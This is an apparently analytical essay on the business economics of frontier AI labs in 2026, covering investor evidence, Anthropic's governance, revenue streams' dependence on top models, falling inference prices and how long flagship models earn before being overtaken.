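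Neither Nvidia nor SSI disclosed the size of Nvidia's investment, but the press put it at $5 billion. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！* (2026) reports that SSI had already raised $7 billion before this deal, which would bring the total to about $12 billion. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) also gives $7 billion but doesn't specify whether that includes Nvidia's money.

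Nvidia looked closely at SSI's secret research before investing. *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (IT之家, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, described this as a rare look at the company's progress. This is the clearest case of an investor accepting a private demonstration in place of a release. But Nvidia had another motive, because SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips and the deal moved a promising customer onto Nvidia's. Globes expected SSI to return the money by buying Nvidia hardware.

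In March 2026, Nvidia had made a similar deal with Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. That lab had not yet released a model either, but it released one in July.

SSI's investors may not wait for ever. Globes reported in August that some were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. One of them, Gavin Baker, had said that SSI would launch its first model that month. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in SSI, wrote that he had been given access to a model whose release would be the most important of the year. He didn't name the developer, and the link to SSI was guesswork. SSI does not appear to have launched a model by early December. If so, the month Baker gave passed without a launch, and there was no sign that SSI's funding was in danger.

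SSI's main weakness as a counterexample is its size. It has a few dozen employees, and everything it has raised, even on the higher count, would pay for about two months of the computing that Anthropic has committed to buy over the coming year. SSI shows that investors will risk several billion dollars on a famous researcher and a private look at the work. OpenAI and Anthropic need sums on the order of $100 billion, and nobody has tested whether investors would put up that much on the same basis.

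### Could a lab prove its progress without a release?

OpenAI's announcement of its March 2026 funding round gives a good idea of the evidence large investors see. The company had raised $122 billion in "committed capital," which includes money promised as well as money received. It cited revenue of $2 billion a month, more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, over 50 million subscribers, and heavy use of the newly launched GPT-5.4. Nearly all of this evidence came from products on sale. A lab that had released nothing for a year could still report revenue and user numbers, but those numbers would reflect its older models and would probably be getting worse.

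Investors can learn things from a release that they can't easily learn from a demonstration. A lab can limit a demonstration to tasks its model does well, but once the model is on sale, thousands of customers try it on their own work, compare it with rivals and decide whether to pay. GPT-6.2, for example, excelled in a few areas, and a selective demonstration might have impressed people, but some early testers disliked it and said so in public.

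A lab can also show progress by publishing results and letting a few partners use the model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, which it called its most powerful model, and restricted it to selected organizations because of its ability to find and exploit security flaws. *Google to invest up to $40B in Anthropic in cash and compute* reported that Google made its pledge of up to $40 billion the same month, so withholding the model from the public clearly didn't deter Google. The case is weaker evidence than it looks, because sales of Anthropic's other models were growing extremely fast at the time and may have been enough to convince Google.

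Private demonstrations suit a small number of large investors who can send in experts and sign confidentiality agreements. They are harder to use once a company is publicly listed. US rules generally forbid a public company to give important information to selected investors without publishing it, unless those investors agree to keep it secret. Anthropic could still announce that it had a stronger model in-house and publish test scores or scientific results. But rivals would then learn how far ahead it was, and shareholders might well ask when they would earn something from the model.

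### What Anthropic can refuse its shareholders

Anthropic's shareholders could not force it to release a model even if most of them wanted to. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. That purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity, and the board could cite it if it held back a profitable model on safety grounds.

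The voting rules matter more. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven co-founders control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. The big business partners mostly hold non-voting shares. Fortune (2026) reported that Google owned about 14% of Anthropic before the listing and that its contract capped its stake at 15%. Google and Amazon have more influence through the computing and credit they supply than through their shares.

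All of this allows Anthropic to refuse without obliging it to. Mowshowitz pointed out that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, which seemed to him better suited to ordinary good governance than to AI safety. He also read the filing as playing down how much Anthropic would give up for safety. The filing describes a plan to use AI to speed up AI development, and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. He concluded that Anthropic would not slow down much unless the rest of the industry did too.

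On this view, the structure protects the founders from shareholders who want a quick release, but gives nobody outside the company a way to stop the founders if they want one themselves. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance those interests, and shareholders are the people most likely to gain from a release.

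## Which AI revenue depends on having the best available model?

Investors judge labs mostly by their sales, so the pressure to release a new model depends on how many sales a lab would lose without it. A developer who pays by the token can switch to a rival's model the day it comes out. Someone who pays $20 a month for ChatGPT may take months to notice that another chatbot is better, and a company that advertises in ChatGPT may not care.

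### Where the money comes from

Anthropic earned $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. Kahn reported that $13.1 billion of it, about 80%, came from businesses that pay by use. OpenAI's revenue is more evenly split. The company earned about $10 billion in the third quarter, and business customers supplied more than half of that for the first time, according to *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026).

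| Revenue stream | OpenAI, run rate in late 2026 | Anthropic, revenue in the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Metered developer access, coding agents and business plans | More than $25 billion | $13.1 billion from businesses that pay by use |
| Consumer subscriptions | Up to about $22 billion | Probably most of the other $3.2 billion |
| Advertising | About $3 billion | None reported |
| Restricted cybersecurity products | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

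The first two OpenAI figures are estimates that assume businesses still supply just over half of a $50 billion run rate. Anthropic's $3.2 billion may include some fixed-fee business plans.

The two labs also count sales through partners differently. A widely reported run rate of $68 billion for OpenAI included its partners' gross revenue, to make it comparable with Anthropic's numbers. OpenAI's own net figure was about $50 billion (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). Comparing each lab's growth over time is therefore safer than comparing their totals.

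### Developers and coding agents

Developers who pay by usage can switch models with very little work. On OpenRouter, which offers models from many companies through one account, they only have to change the model's name in their program. OpenRouter's data are therefore good evidence of what developers do when a better model appears.

GPT-6 Astra, the strongest version of GPT-6, had 23.9% of estimated spending on OpenRouter about two weeks after OpenAI released it in September, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Huxiu. GPT-6.2 Astra had only 5.9% about two weeks after its release. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released 19 days after GPT-6, reached 33.4% in its fourth week.

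The investment firm Activant Capital found in *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) that a model's intelligence rank was the only factor that helped much in predicting its use on OpenRouter. Value for money didn't help at all. But habit seems to matter a little even there, since Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 was the fifth most used model although developers could have chosen others that were both cheaper and smarter.

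Buyers probably switch models more slowly than OpenRouter's data suggests. Activant estimated that OpenRouter handles only 5% to 10% of the world's AI tokens, and that startups and early experiments make up a disproportionate share of its use. Large companies mostly buy through the big cloud providers, where they also have to consider compliance and where their data goes. A company that has built a product around one model has to retest the product before switching to another.

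Coding agents are programs that write, test and fix code with little supervision, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Estimates of their revenue are rough. *Anthropic's $965B IPO*, a post on the anonymous blog AI Tool Briefing, put Claude Code's annualized revenue at more than $2.5 billion in February, when Anthropic's was $14 billion. It also cited reports from the spring that Claude Code supplied 50% to 60% of Anthropic's revenue. If both estimates are right, Claude Code accounted for most of Anthropic's revenue growth in those months.

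Programmers are by far the most valuable users. In the third quarter, Claude Enterprise users who did not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of those who did spent about 20 times as much, or close to $1,500 a month, according to Huxiu. People who spend that much on a tool tend to notice when it gets worse. An agent that works alone for an hour and gets the answer wrong also wastes a programmer's time, which can easily cost more than the tokens.

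GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's independent test of coding agents, and it scored below Anthropic's Fable 5.2. Forlini reported that one well-known early tester did not recommend GPT-6.2 Astra over Opus 5.5 for coding.

Switching coding agents is harder than switching models on OpenRouter, but large companies do it. Microsoft canceled most of its internal Claude Code licenses at the end of its financial year and moved thousands of employees to GitHub Copilot, its own product. Activant reported that the reason was cost, so Microsoft wasn't looking for a better model. Some coding tools offer models from several labs, so programmers can change models without changing tools. OpenAI had decided to stop supplying one of these tools, Grok Build (formerly Cursor), but reversed the decision in early December, when it badly needed sales.

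### Office workers and consumers

For office work, a slightly better model is worth less than one that works with a company's existing software. Blake found that OpenAI's business customers cared about productivity and connecting AI to their existing systems. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, so it is already familiar to many employees when their employer buys it.

OpenAI has tried to sell more by making its products easier to buy, including through two deals that did not require a better model. In November it began selling ChatGPT Enterprise through Amazon's online marketplace for business software. In December the software company Salesforce agreed to provide ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex to all its developers and office staff.

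Once a company has reviewed an AI product's security and trained its staff to use it, replacing it takes time. Contracts do little further to stop Anthropic's customers from leaving, because those customers have committed to little in advance. In *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, the research firm Forrester advised buyers to resist long-term contracts so that they could leave more easily.

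Consumers can cancel a subscription quickly, but most have little reason to. PitchBook (2026) said that consumer retention depends on behavior rather than contracts. ChatGPT passed 100 million paying users in December. If they were all consumers, the estimate in the table would come to at most about $18 each a month, close to the standard plan's price of $20.

A better model also does little to increase what an existing subscriber pays. Someone on the $20 plan who starts using ChatGPT twice as much costs OpenAI more to serve but still pays $20 unless they upgrade. This may be why OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in early December that the number of users would no longer be the company's main measure of success before it goes public. Huxiu reported that he replaced it with "time-discounted revenue," which favors work that brings in money soon.

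Better rival models could still reduce consumer revenue. In October and November, neither consumers nor businesses increased their spending as much as OpenAI had hoped, according to the Korean report *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026). A better model could also attract new subscribers, even if existing ones keep paying the same amount.

### Advertisers and security teams

Advertisers pay for an audience, so they care about model quality only if it affects how many people use ChatGPT. OpenAI's advertising run rate rose from $2 billion to $3 billion in less than a month while its total run rate was flat. The $3 billion figure overstates typical sales because it is based on Cyber Monday, one of the biggest online shopping days of the year. Even so, advertising grew while OpenAI's newest model was disappointing its other customers. Advertising is still only about 6% of the company's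 run rate. Anthropic did not mention advertising in its S-1, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026).

Revenue from restricted cybersecurity products depends heavily on having the best model. OpenAI sells security products through its Daybreak program, and Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos in April. A security team wants to find flaws before attackers do, so a model that misses flaws an attacker's model can find is worth much less to it. Switching is difficult because few labs have such models and they choose who can use them. But a lab can sell these products without offering its best model to the public, so this revenue creates little pressure for a general release.

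### What happened when the lead changed

The second half of 2026 came closest to testing how sales respond to model quality. OpenAI's revenue grew nearly 50% in the third quarter as demand picked up for its recent models and business products, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its run rate then stayed at about $50 billion for two months. Anthropic had a slower third quarter, when customers liked its models less, but recovered in October.

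| Date | OpenAI run rate | Anthropic run rate |
|---|---|---|
| End of June | About $28 billion | |
| July | | $65 billion |
| Mid-August | More than $40 billion | |
| End of September | About $50 billion | $71 billion |
| End of October | | $81 billion |
| End of November | About $50 billion | |

The June figure follows from Wheatley's report that OpenAI told investors its run rate grew 77% during the third quarter. The August figure comes from PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026).

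GPT-6 came out only in September, so it did not start OpenAI's growth that quarter, though it may have kept it going. If these figures use the same accounting, more than half of the quarter's growth had happened by mid-August. Growth did not visibly speed up after the launch. Blake credited the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, along with coding agents and ChatGPT Work, a product for businesses.

GPT-6.2 is an even weaker explanation for the stall. Insiders partly blamed it for OpenAI's 20% shortfall, but OpenAI didn't release it until November 17, about seven weeks into the nearly nine-week period. A disappointing model could have prevented a recovery in late November, but it couldn't have stopped growth in October.

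Stronger competition fits the dates more closely. Opus 5.5 arrived 19 days after GPT-6, and Google released Gemini 4 Argon on October 13 at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price. Part of the shortfall may also reflect an unrealistic forecast. OpenAI had expected its run rate to reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year, which required growing another 40% in three months.

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, then grew 47% in the third. The company's first estimate for the third quarter was 45% (*Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, Wheatley, 2026). Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown to people disliking three Opus models in a row (4.7, 4.8 and 5), how impressive GPT-6 Astra was, and Fable's problems over data retention. He also mentioned claims that customers use less AI in the summer.

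The summer is probably not the main reason, since OpenAI's business run rate still doubled. But the quarter as a whole is poor evidence that having a weaker model hurts a lab's revenue. Although this was supposed to be a bad quarter for Anthropic and a good one for OpenAI, Anthropic grew almost as fast in percentage terms and added more revenue, about $5.4 billion against OpenAI's $3.3 billion.

Monthly figures are clearer. Anthropic's run rate rose by only about $6 billion between July and the end of September. It then rose by $10 billion in October alone (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). OpenAI was adding several billion dollars a month until September, and then added almost nothing. Growth seems to have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic at about the time that Opus 5.5 overtook GPT-6 with developers.

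Run rates are weak evidence for this conclusion. OpenAI's is partly a forecast because it combines subscription income with projected customer usage over the year, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). One month of growth may not last, and Anthropic warned in the same filing that its growth could slow, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026). The labs also changed their prices and products along with their models, so nobody can isolate the effect of model quality.

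It is fairly clear that when OpenAI fell behind, it stopped growing but kept the revenue it had. By the end of November it was earning about $1 billion a month less than planned. That shortfall hurts a company trying to raise money, but it is very different from losing customers. Two months may be too short for large companies to leave, though.

### Buyers who choose cheaper models

Many buyers have started asking whether they need the best model. Uber spent its annual budget for AI coding by April, then capped each engineer's spending at $1,500 a month per tool. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* describes a customer that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. It also quotes the entrepreneur Matt Rogers, who called the risk of companies moving to cheaper models "existential" for the labs.

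Some of the demand for the best models comes from buyers who choose the strongest model by default, without checking whether a cheaper one would do. They may stop doing so once their finance department reviews the bill.

In *When will language models be good enough?*, the AI researcher Colin Raffel (2026) argued that weaker models already suffice for many tasks. In his example, a programmer asked Fable to fix a small bug in a user interface, and it built a whole system for running the app and taking screenshots before changing two lines of code. Raffel thought a weaker model with the right tools would have done the job better. He also cited reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are now nearly as useful for coding as the best closed models of late 2025.

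Usage data partly support him. According to Activant, the models that process the most tokens on OpenRouter are open-weight, but most of the money goes to closed models. OpenRouter's data leave out much of the use of open-weight models, because it does not offer fine-tuned ones (models that a customer has trained further for a particular task). Fireworks, which runs many of these, says it processes about nine times as many tokens a day as OpenRouter. The software company Notion, for example, used fine-tuned models to cut its response time from 2 seconds to 0.35 seconds.

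This trend could make labs more dependent on their best models. If cheap models take over routine work, such as summarizing email, the labs will be left with customers who have difficult problems and care most about quality. A lab could avoid this by selling good cheap models of its own, but its margins on them would probably be thin because many companies can offer something similar.

### Best in the world, or best the lab has?

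A lab has to match its rivals' models to keep its customers, but it may not need to release its best model to do so. Opus 5.5, for example, was not Anthropic's most capable model, but according to Huxiu it performed about as well as Fable 5.1 on most tasks at 40% of the price. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 also cost customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5. Customers who switched from Opus 5 and did the same amount of work would therefore have paid Anthropic about 40% less. Anthropic's run rate instead rose by $10 billion in October, so customers must have bought much more work, including from its other models.

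Anthropic doesn't push most customers towards its strongest model. When it announced Fable 5.2 in November, it recommended Opus 5.5 for most coding and office work. According to an unconfirmed figure, Fable brought in only 11% of Anthropic's revenue, which is consistent with this advice.

This doesn't prove that Anthropic could have kept Fable private at little cost. Fable was on sale the whole time, and without it Anthropic might have lost customers to GPT-6 before Opus 5.5 was ready.

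OpenAI's experience supports the same distinction. GPT-6 Astra only tied with Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's general test of intelligence, but it cost 40% as much per task, and developers bought a lot of it. GPT-6.2 Astra was newer, but releasing it did little for sales because rivals had improved in the meantime. Customers wanted the best value among the strongest models on the market, and OpenAI could not provide that just by releasing its newest model.

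### Which streams depend on it most?

The list below ranks revenue streams from most to least dependent on having the best available model. The evidence is strongest for developers and weakest for cybersecurity, where nobody has published sales figures. OpenAI earns up to half of its revenue from the bottom two streams, while Anthropic earns at most a fifth from them. Anthropic therefore has more to lose if its models fall behind, although OpenAI needs business customers for much of its planned growth.

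1. Restricted cybersecurity products: buyers need a model at least as good as the ones attackers use. They may even need the lab's own best model, but the lab can supply it privately.
2. Coding agents: heavy users spend up to about $1,500 a month and notice quickly when a rival's tool works better. They need a model close to the best on sale, which Opus 5.5 provided without being Anthropic's strongest.
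3. Metered developer access: switching is even easier than for coding agents, but this stream includes a lot of routine work for which buyers want the cheapest adequate model.
4. Business subscriptions for office work: security reviews, staff training and connections to other software slow customers down. A lab could probably be somewhat behind for several months before many of them left.
5. Consumer subscriptions: most people pay a flat fee out of habit. Falling behind probably costs a lab new subscribers before it costs many existing ones.
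6. Advertising: revenue depends on how many people use a free product and what they want to buy. A lab could serve them with a much weaker model, as long as they kept coming back.

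## How long does a model earn before it is undercut or overtaken?

The customers who pay labs the most want a model close to the best on sale, so a new model earns well only while it stays close. A cheaper model that does the same work can undercut it, or a better one can overtake it. In 2026, labs released cheaper models about as good as their flagships three to six weeks after the flagships launched, and replaced the flagships after roughly two to three months.

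A model's earning life is how long it earns a good margin. Outsiders can't observe this directly, because labs report revenue for the whole company, not for each model. Prices, release dates and rivals' test scores are the best available substitutes.

### How fast the price of a given ability falls

To measure how fast AI gets cheaper, researchers pick a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and find the cheapest model that could reach it at each date. They fit a line to the logarithm of the price over time, and the slope gives the yearly rate of decline. Suppose the only model that can answer 80% of a set of science questions costs $10 to run on the test. If, a year later, a different model matches that score for $1, the price of that ability has fallen tenfold, even if the first model still costs $10.

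The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, on PhD-level science questions had been falling 40-fold a year. Across six benchmarks, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score and the subject. The fastest declines were all recent, and Epoch AI was unsure they would last.

Newer estimates are much lower. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) put the trend at very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year and called the earlier figures less than ideal evidence. Those figures did not account for reasoning models, which use many more tokens because they work through a problem at length before answering. Developers may also have tuned small models to do well on those tests.

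The newer essay gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. One OpenAI model used about 43 million tokens to answer about 27% of them in April 2025, and another used only 5 million in December. The later model cost more per token, so the total cost fell by only a factor of three in eight months, equivalent to a factor of about five per year.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also found a 5-fold to 10-fold decline. They counted the tokens each model used on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering, then multiplied that count by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. Their main estimate covers only models that offered better value than anything before them. Across all the models, prices fell about half as fast.

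A simpler comparison gives a similar answer. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* (Dubach, 2026) reports that matching GPT-4's original performance on science questions cost $30 per million input tokens in early 2023 and less than 10 cents three years later. The price fell by an average of nearly sevenfold a year.

### Why the rate varies so much

Prices fall fastest for the hardest work. On the science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with only 1.7-fold for the lowest band. They suggested that developers of stronger models make more use of distillation and of designs that run only part of the model for each token. The first model to reach a new score is usually large and inefficient, which leaves a lot of room to cut costs. Epoch AI also thought that models below a certain size are probably too small to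 be generally useful, which would limit how cheap simple work can get.

Some of the variation comes from how prices are measured. Distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than on real work, so prices seem to fall fastest on tests that are easy to train for. The estimates also depend on the statistical method. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks* fitted three kinds of line to the same coding data and found that costs halved every 2.4, 1.4 or 1.0 months, which is a yearly decline of about 30-fold, 365-fold or more than 3,000-fold.

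An annual 5-fold to 10-fold decline means prices drop by 13% to 17% a month. At the 31-fold rate, they drop by 25% a month, so a lab that charged the market price for a newly reached ability could lose half its price per token in under three months.

Falling prices need not reduce a lab's profit as much if its costs are falling too. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better algorithms alone cut costs by a factor of three each year, and that cheaper hardware cut them further. They also found that prices for closed models fell only slightly faster than prices for open-weight models, whose providers have little margin to give up. This suggests that, at least until November 2025, most of the price decline came from lower costs rather than from labs accepting less profit.

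### Why the newest models don't get cheaper

The price of the newest model can stay the same or rise even as the price of old abilities falls sharply. Tunguz (2026) found in *The Unsustainable Subsidy* that the list prices of flagship models fell for a while and then rose. Using the best model has also become more expensive because it is usually larger and reasons for longer. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the cost of running frontier models on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

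Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 4.8, according to *大模型的价格战，打到硅谷了* (降噪NoNoise, 2026). OpenAI priced GPT-5.6 Sol the same as GPT-5.5, at $5 and $30, but then launched GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50. Both labs still charged a premium for their most capable model, but each soon sold a similar model for much less.

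| Flagship, at $10 / $50 | Cheaper model from the same lab | Gap between launches | Price of the cheaper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 9 | Opus 5, July 24 | 45 days | $5 / $25 |
| Fable 5.1, September 1 | Opus 5.5, September 22 | 21 days | $4 / $20 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 3 | GPT-6.1 Sol, September 29 | 26 days | $2 / $10 |

The cheaper models were not perfect substitutes. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 came within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score on a coding benchmark at half the cost per task. However, in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, Woolf (2026) reported that users had mixed opinions of Opus 5. He found GPT-6.1 Sol comparable to Astra in his own work, and rated Opus 5.5 above Fable 5.1. Fable 5 had even less time to earn before it was undercut than the table suggests, because it was off sale for part of June and returned only on July 1.

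A lab might undercut its own flagship because a rival will if it doesn't. On July 9, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol at half of Fable 5's input price and 60% of its output price, and repeatedly compared the two models in its announcement. Anthropic put Opus 5 on sale fifteen days later. A smaller model also uses fewer chips per customer, which helps a lab that is short of chips.

### The price cuts of 2026

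Google first cut prices for consumers, lowering its entry-level AI subscription from $7.99 to $4.99 a month in June, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026).

In July, Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese developer Moonshot released new, cheap models within eight days, according to Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment*. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 competed with Opus 4.8 on some benchmarks at a fraction of the price, and SpaceX's Grok 4.5 competed with Opus 4.8 on coding for less than half the price.

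Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the strongest of the three. It ranked third on Artificial Analysis's general index, behind Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. In one public ranking, it beat the standard version of Opus 4.8, which, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), had been at the frontier "just weeks ago." Moonshot planned to let anyone download K3, although its size makes it expensive to run.

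OpenAI and Anthropic then cut their own prices repeatedly. The table follows Woolf's timeline and gives dollars per million input and output tokens.

| Date | Lab | Change |
|---|---|---|
| July 30 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, from $1 / $6 to $0.20 / $1.20 |
| August 10 | Anthropic | Sonnet 5's temporary launch price of $2 / $10 becomes permanent |
| August 21 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol from $5 / $30 to $4 / $20, for three months |
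| September 1 | Anthropic | Fable 5.1 at Fable 5's list price, but with a 75% cut in the charge for stored text |
| September 22 | Anthropic | Opus 5.5 at $4 / $20, where Opus 5 had cost $5 / $25 |
| September 22 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol at $2 / $10 and GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 / $0.50 |
| September 29 | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol at GPT-6 Sol's price, with half the charge for stored text |

The charge for stored text matters more than it may seem, because a coding agent rereads the whole conversation at every step. Providers charge less for text they have already processed and stored. Woolf estimated that the September 1 change made Fable 70% to 75% cheaper to use, although its list price looked the same. That would be right if stored text made up nearly the whole bill. If it makes up nearly all the tokens but a smaller part of the bill, because each token costs so little, the saving is probably nearer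 half.

The labs also competed on terms other than list price. 降噪NoNoise reported that OpenAI reset subscribers' usage limits almost every time it gained another million users, while Anthropic kept extending subscribers' access to Fable 5.

Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, that this price war was making it harder for the labs to profit from their models. Both labs said they were passing on savings: Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 needs less computing to serve than Opus 5, and OpenAI credited improvements in caching and inference. Competition and lower costs could both explain the cuts. Woolf doubted that anyone would cut a price by 80% without outside pressure, and noted that without the cut, Luna would have been worse value than an open-weight model from DeepSeek.

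Lower prices have not yet reduced sales. Woolf cited data from Vercel, a company that routes customers' requests to many models, which showed that the average cost per token had fallen to 43% of its April level by the autumn. Total spending rose over the same months because customers bought so much more. Dubach pointed out that Amazon's cloud business has cut prices 134 times since 2006 and still reached a record operating margin of 39.5% in early 2025. He doubted that AI labs could do the same, because their customers can switch too easily.

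### What GPT-5 earned

Sevilla and colleagues tried to work out whether GPT-5 paid for itself before something better replaced it. They published their study in January 2026 and raised their estimate of inference costs in March because of new information, so older copies show a higher gross margin.

OpenAI's finances cover the whole company, so the study could not isolate one model's earnings. It instead estimated earnings for the "GPT-5 bundle," everything OpenAI offered while GPT-5 was its flagship, including ChatGPT, API access, GPT-5.1 and the older GPT-4o. The period runs from GPT-5's release on August 7, 2025, to GPT-5.2's release on December 11. The study stops there because GPT-5.2 seemed to be a substantially new model, despite its name.

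Over those four months, OpenAI had about $6 billion in revenue and spent about $4 billion on inference, nearly half of it for free users. That left a gross profit of about $2 billion, a margin of roughly 30%. Non-research staff, marketing and administration used up nearly all of that profit, and OpenAI also owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue. The bundle therefore probably lost money even before research costs.

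OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research between April 2025, when it released its previous major model, o3, and the launch of GPT-5. The gross profit covered only 40% of that. Even at a 45% margin, the top of the study's range, the profit would have been only $2.7 billion.

Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that the $5 billion figure is somewhat arbitrary. It includes all of OpenAI's research in those months. It leaves out the earlier reasoning models that GPT-5 built on, and the work on GPT-5.1, which OpenAI presumably did while GPT-5 was on sale. Some of the research will also help future models, so arguably not all of its cost should be counted against GPT-5. If the study had counted only research spending from the last six weeks or so before launch, GPT-5 would have roughly broken even.

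The $6 billion revenue figure has a similar problem, because many ChatGPT subscribers would have kept paying if GPT-5 had come out later. The model itself must have added much less. The study shows whether OpenAI's sales covered its research at the time, but not how much OpenAI gained by releasing GPT-5 when it did.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook GPT-5 about three months after its release. But OpenAI's monthly revenue kept growing, from about $1 billion in July to about $1.7 billion in December. A company's revenue can keep growing after its model falls behind on tests, at least in a market growing this fast.

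Over the study's longer period, which includes GPT-5.2, gross profit reached about $4 billion by early March 2026, but research costs rose to more than $7 billion. Sevilla and colleagues thought another three months of sales might cover the difference. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on March 5, replacing GPT-5.2 as its flagship after 84 days. Whether later sales should count towards the total depends on how much of GPT-5.4 was new.

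### Amodei's model-by-model accounting

Amodei has argued that a lab can lose more money every year even if each of its models is profitable. In his example, which uses invented numbers, each model earns twice what it cost to train, but the next one costs ten times as much to train. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes at length the conversation with Stripe co-founder John Collison in which he gave the example.

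| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None | $100 million | –$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | –$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | –$8 billion |

If each model were a separate company, the 2023 company would have spent $100 million and earned $200 million. The lab's losses grow only because it is paying for a much larger model while collecting revenue from a smaller one.

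The example leaves out inference. Including it changes the picture at GPT-5's margin, although Amodei suggested that it would not fundamentally do so. A lab that keeps a third of its revenue after paying for inference needs $3 of sales to recover every $1 of development cost. At the two-thirds margin Amodei used in his example for Patel, it needs $1.50. GPT-5 brought in about $1.20 for every $1 spent on research in the preceding four months, so it would have fallen short at either margin.

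The bundle earned a gross profit of about $0.5 billion a month. At that rate, it would have needed ten months to cover $5 billion, but it had only four.

This doesn't refute Amodei, because he counted only the cost of training a model, while Sevilla and colleagues counted all research. GPT-5 may well have made money if its own training is the only research counted. But a lab can't produce a successful model without running experiments that fail, so counting all research better shows whether the lab can pay its bills. Amodei was also describing a pattern he had presumably seen at Anthropic, and nobody has published a comparable study of an Anthropic model.

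He expected this pattern of growing losses to end in one of two ways. Models could reach a size that labs can't exceed, after which training costs would level off and the business would be very profitable. Or models could stop improving, leaving a lab with little to show for the huge sum it spent on the last one. In the first case, a lab could sell the same model for years, unless a rival caught up and undercut it.

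### Why build a model that loses money?

A model can lose money over its own life and still be a good investment. Sevilla and colleagues noted that it helps a lab raise money and attracts customers who may stay to buy the next model, which may earn far more. The research also carries over to later models. If half of the $5 billion went towards them, GPT-5 came fairly close to covering the other half.

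Investors often accept years of losses from a fast-growing company. Sevilla and colleagues gave the example of Uber, which lost $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year in 2023. They expected that labs could widen their margins in several ways, including advertising, cheaper inference and specializing in different kinds of work. They also thought models could stay relevant longer than GPT-5 had.

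These are long-term reasons to build models, and only some of them require a quick release. A lab that keeps a model to itself still learns from the research, but the model doesn't attract customers.

### Have earning lives become shorter?

OpenAI and Anthropic release models much more often than they used to. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that the two labs released a leading model every 51 days on average between late 2025 and August 2026. The average was 120 days from September 2024 to late 2025, and 213 days before that.

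The pace of releases has changed little since late 2025. OpenAI replaced its flagships from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra after 84, 49, 77, 56 and 75 days, an average of 68. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had averaged 63. Anthropic replaced Opus 4.5 after 73 days, Opus 4.6 after 70 and Fable 5 after 84. None of these models lasted the four months that Sevilla and colleagues gave the GPT-5 bundle, but some of their successors may have been small revisions, like GPT-5.1.

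A model that loses first place may still be the best at something. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164 on Epoch's general index, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164. Since programmers are the labs' most valuable users, Fable 5.1 may have lost little by coming second overall.

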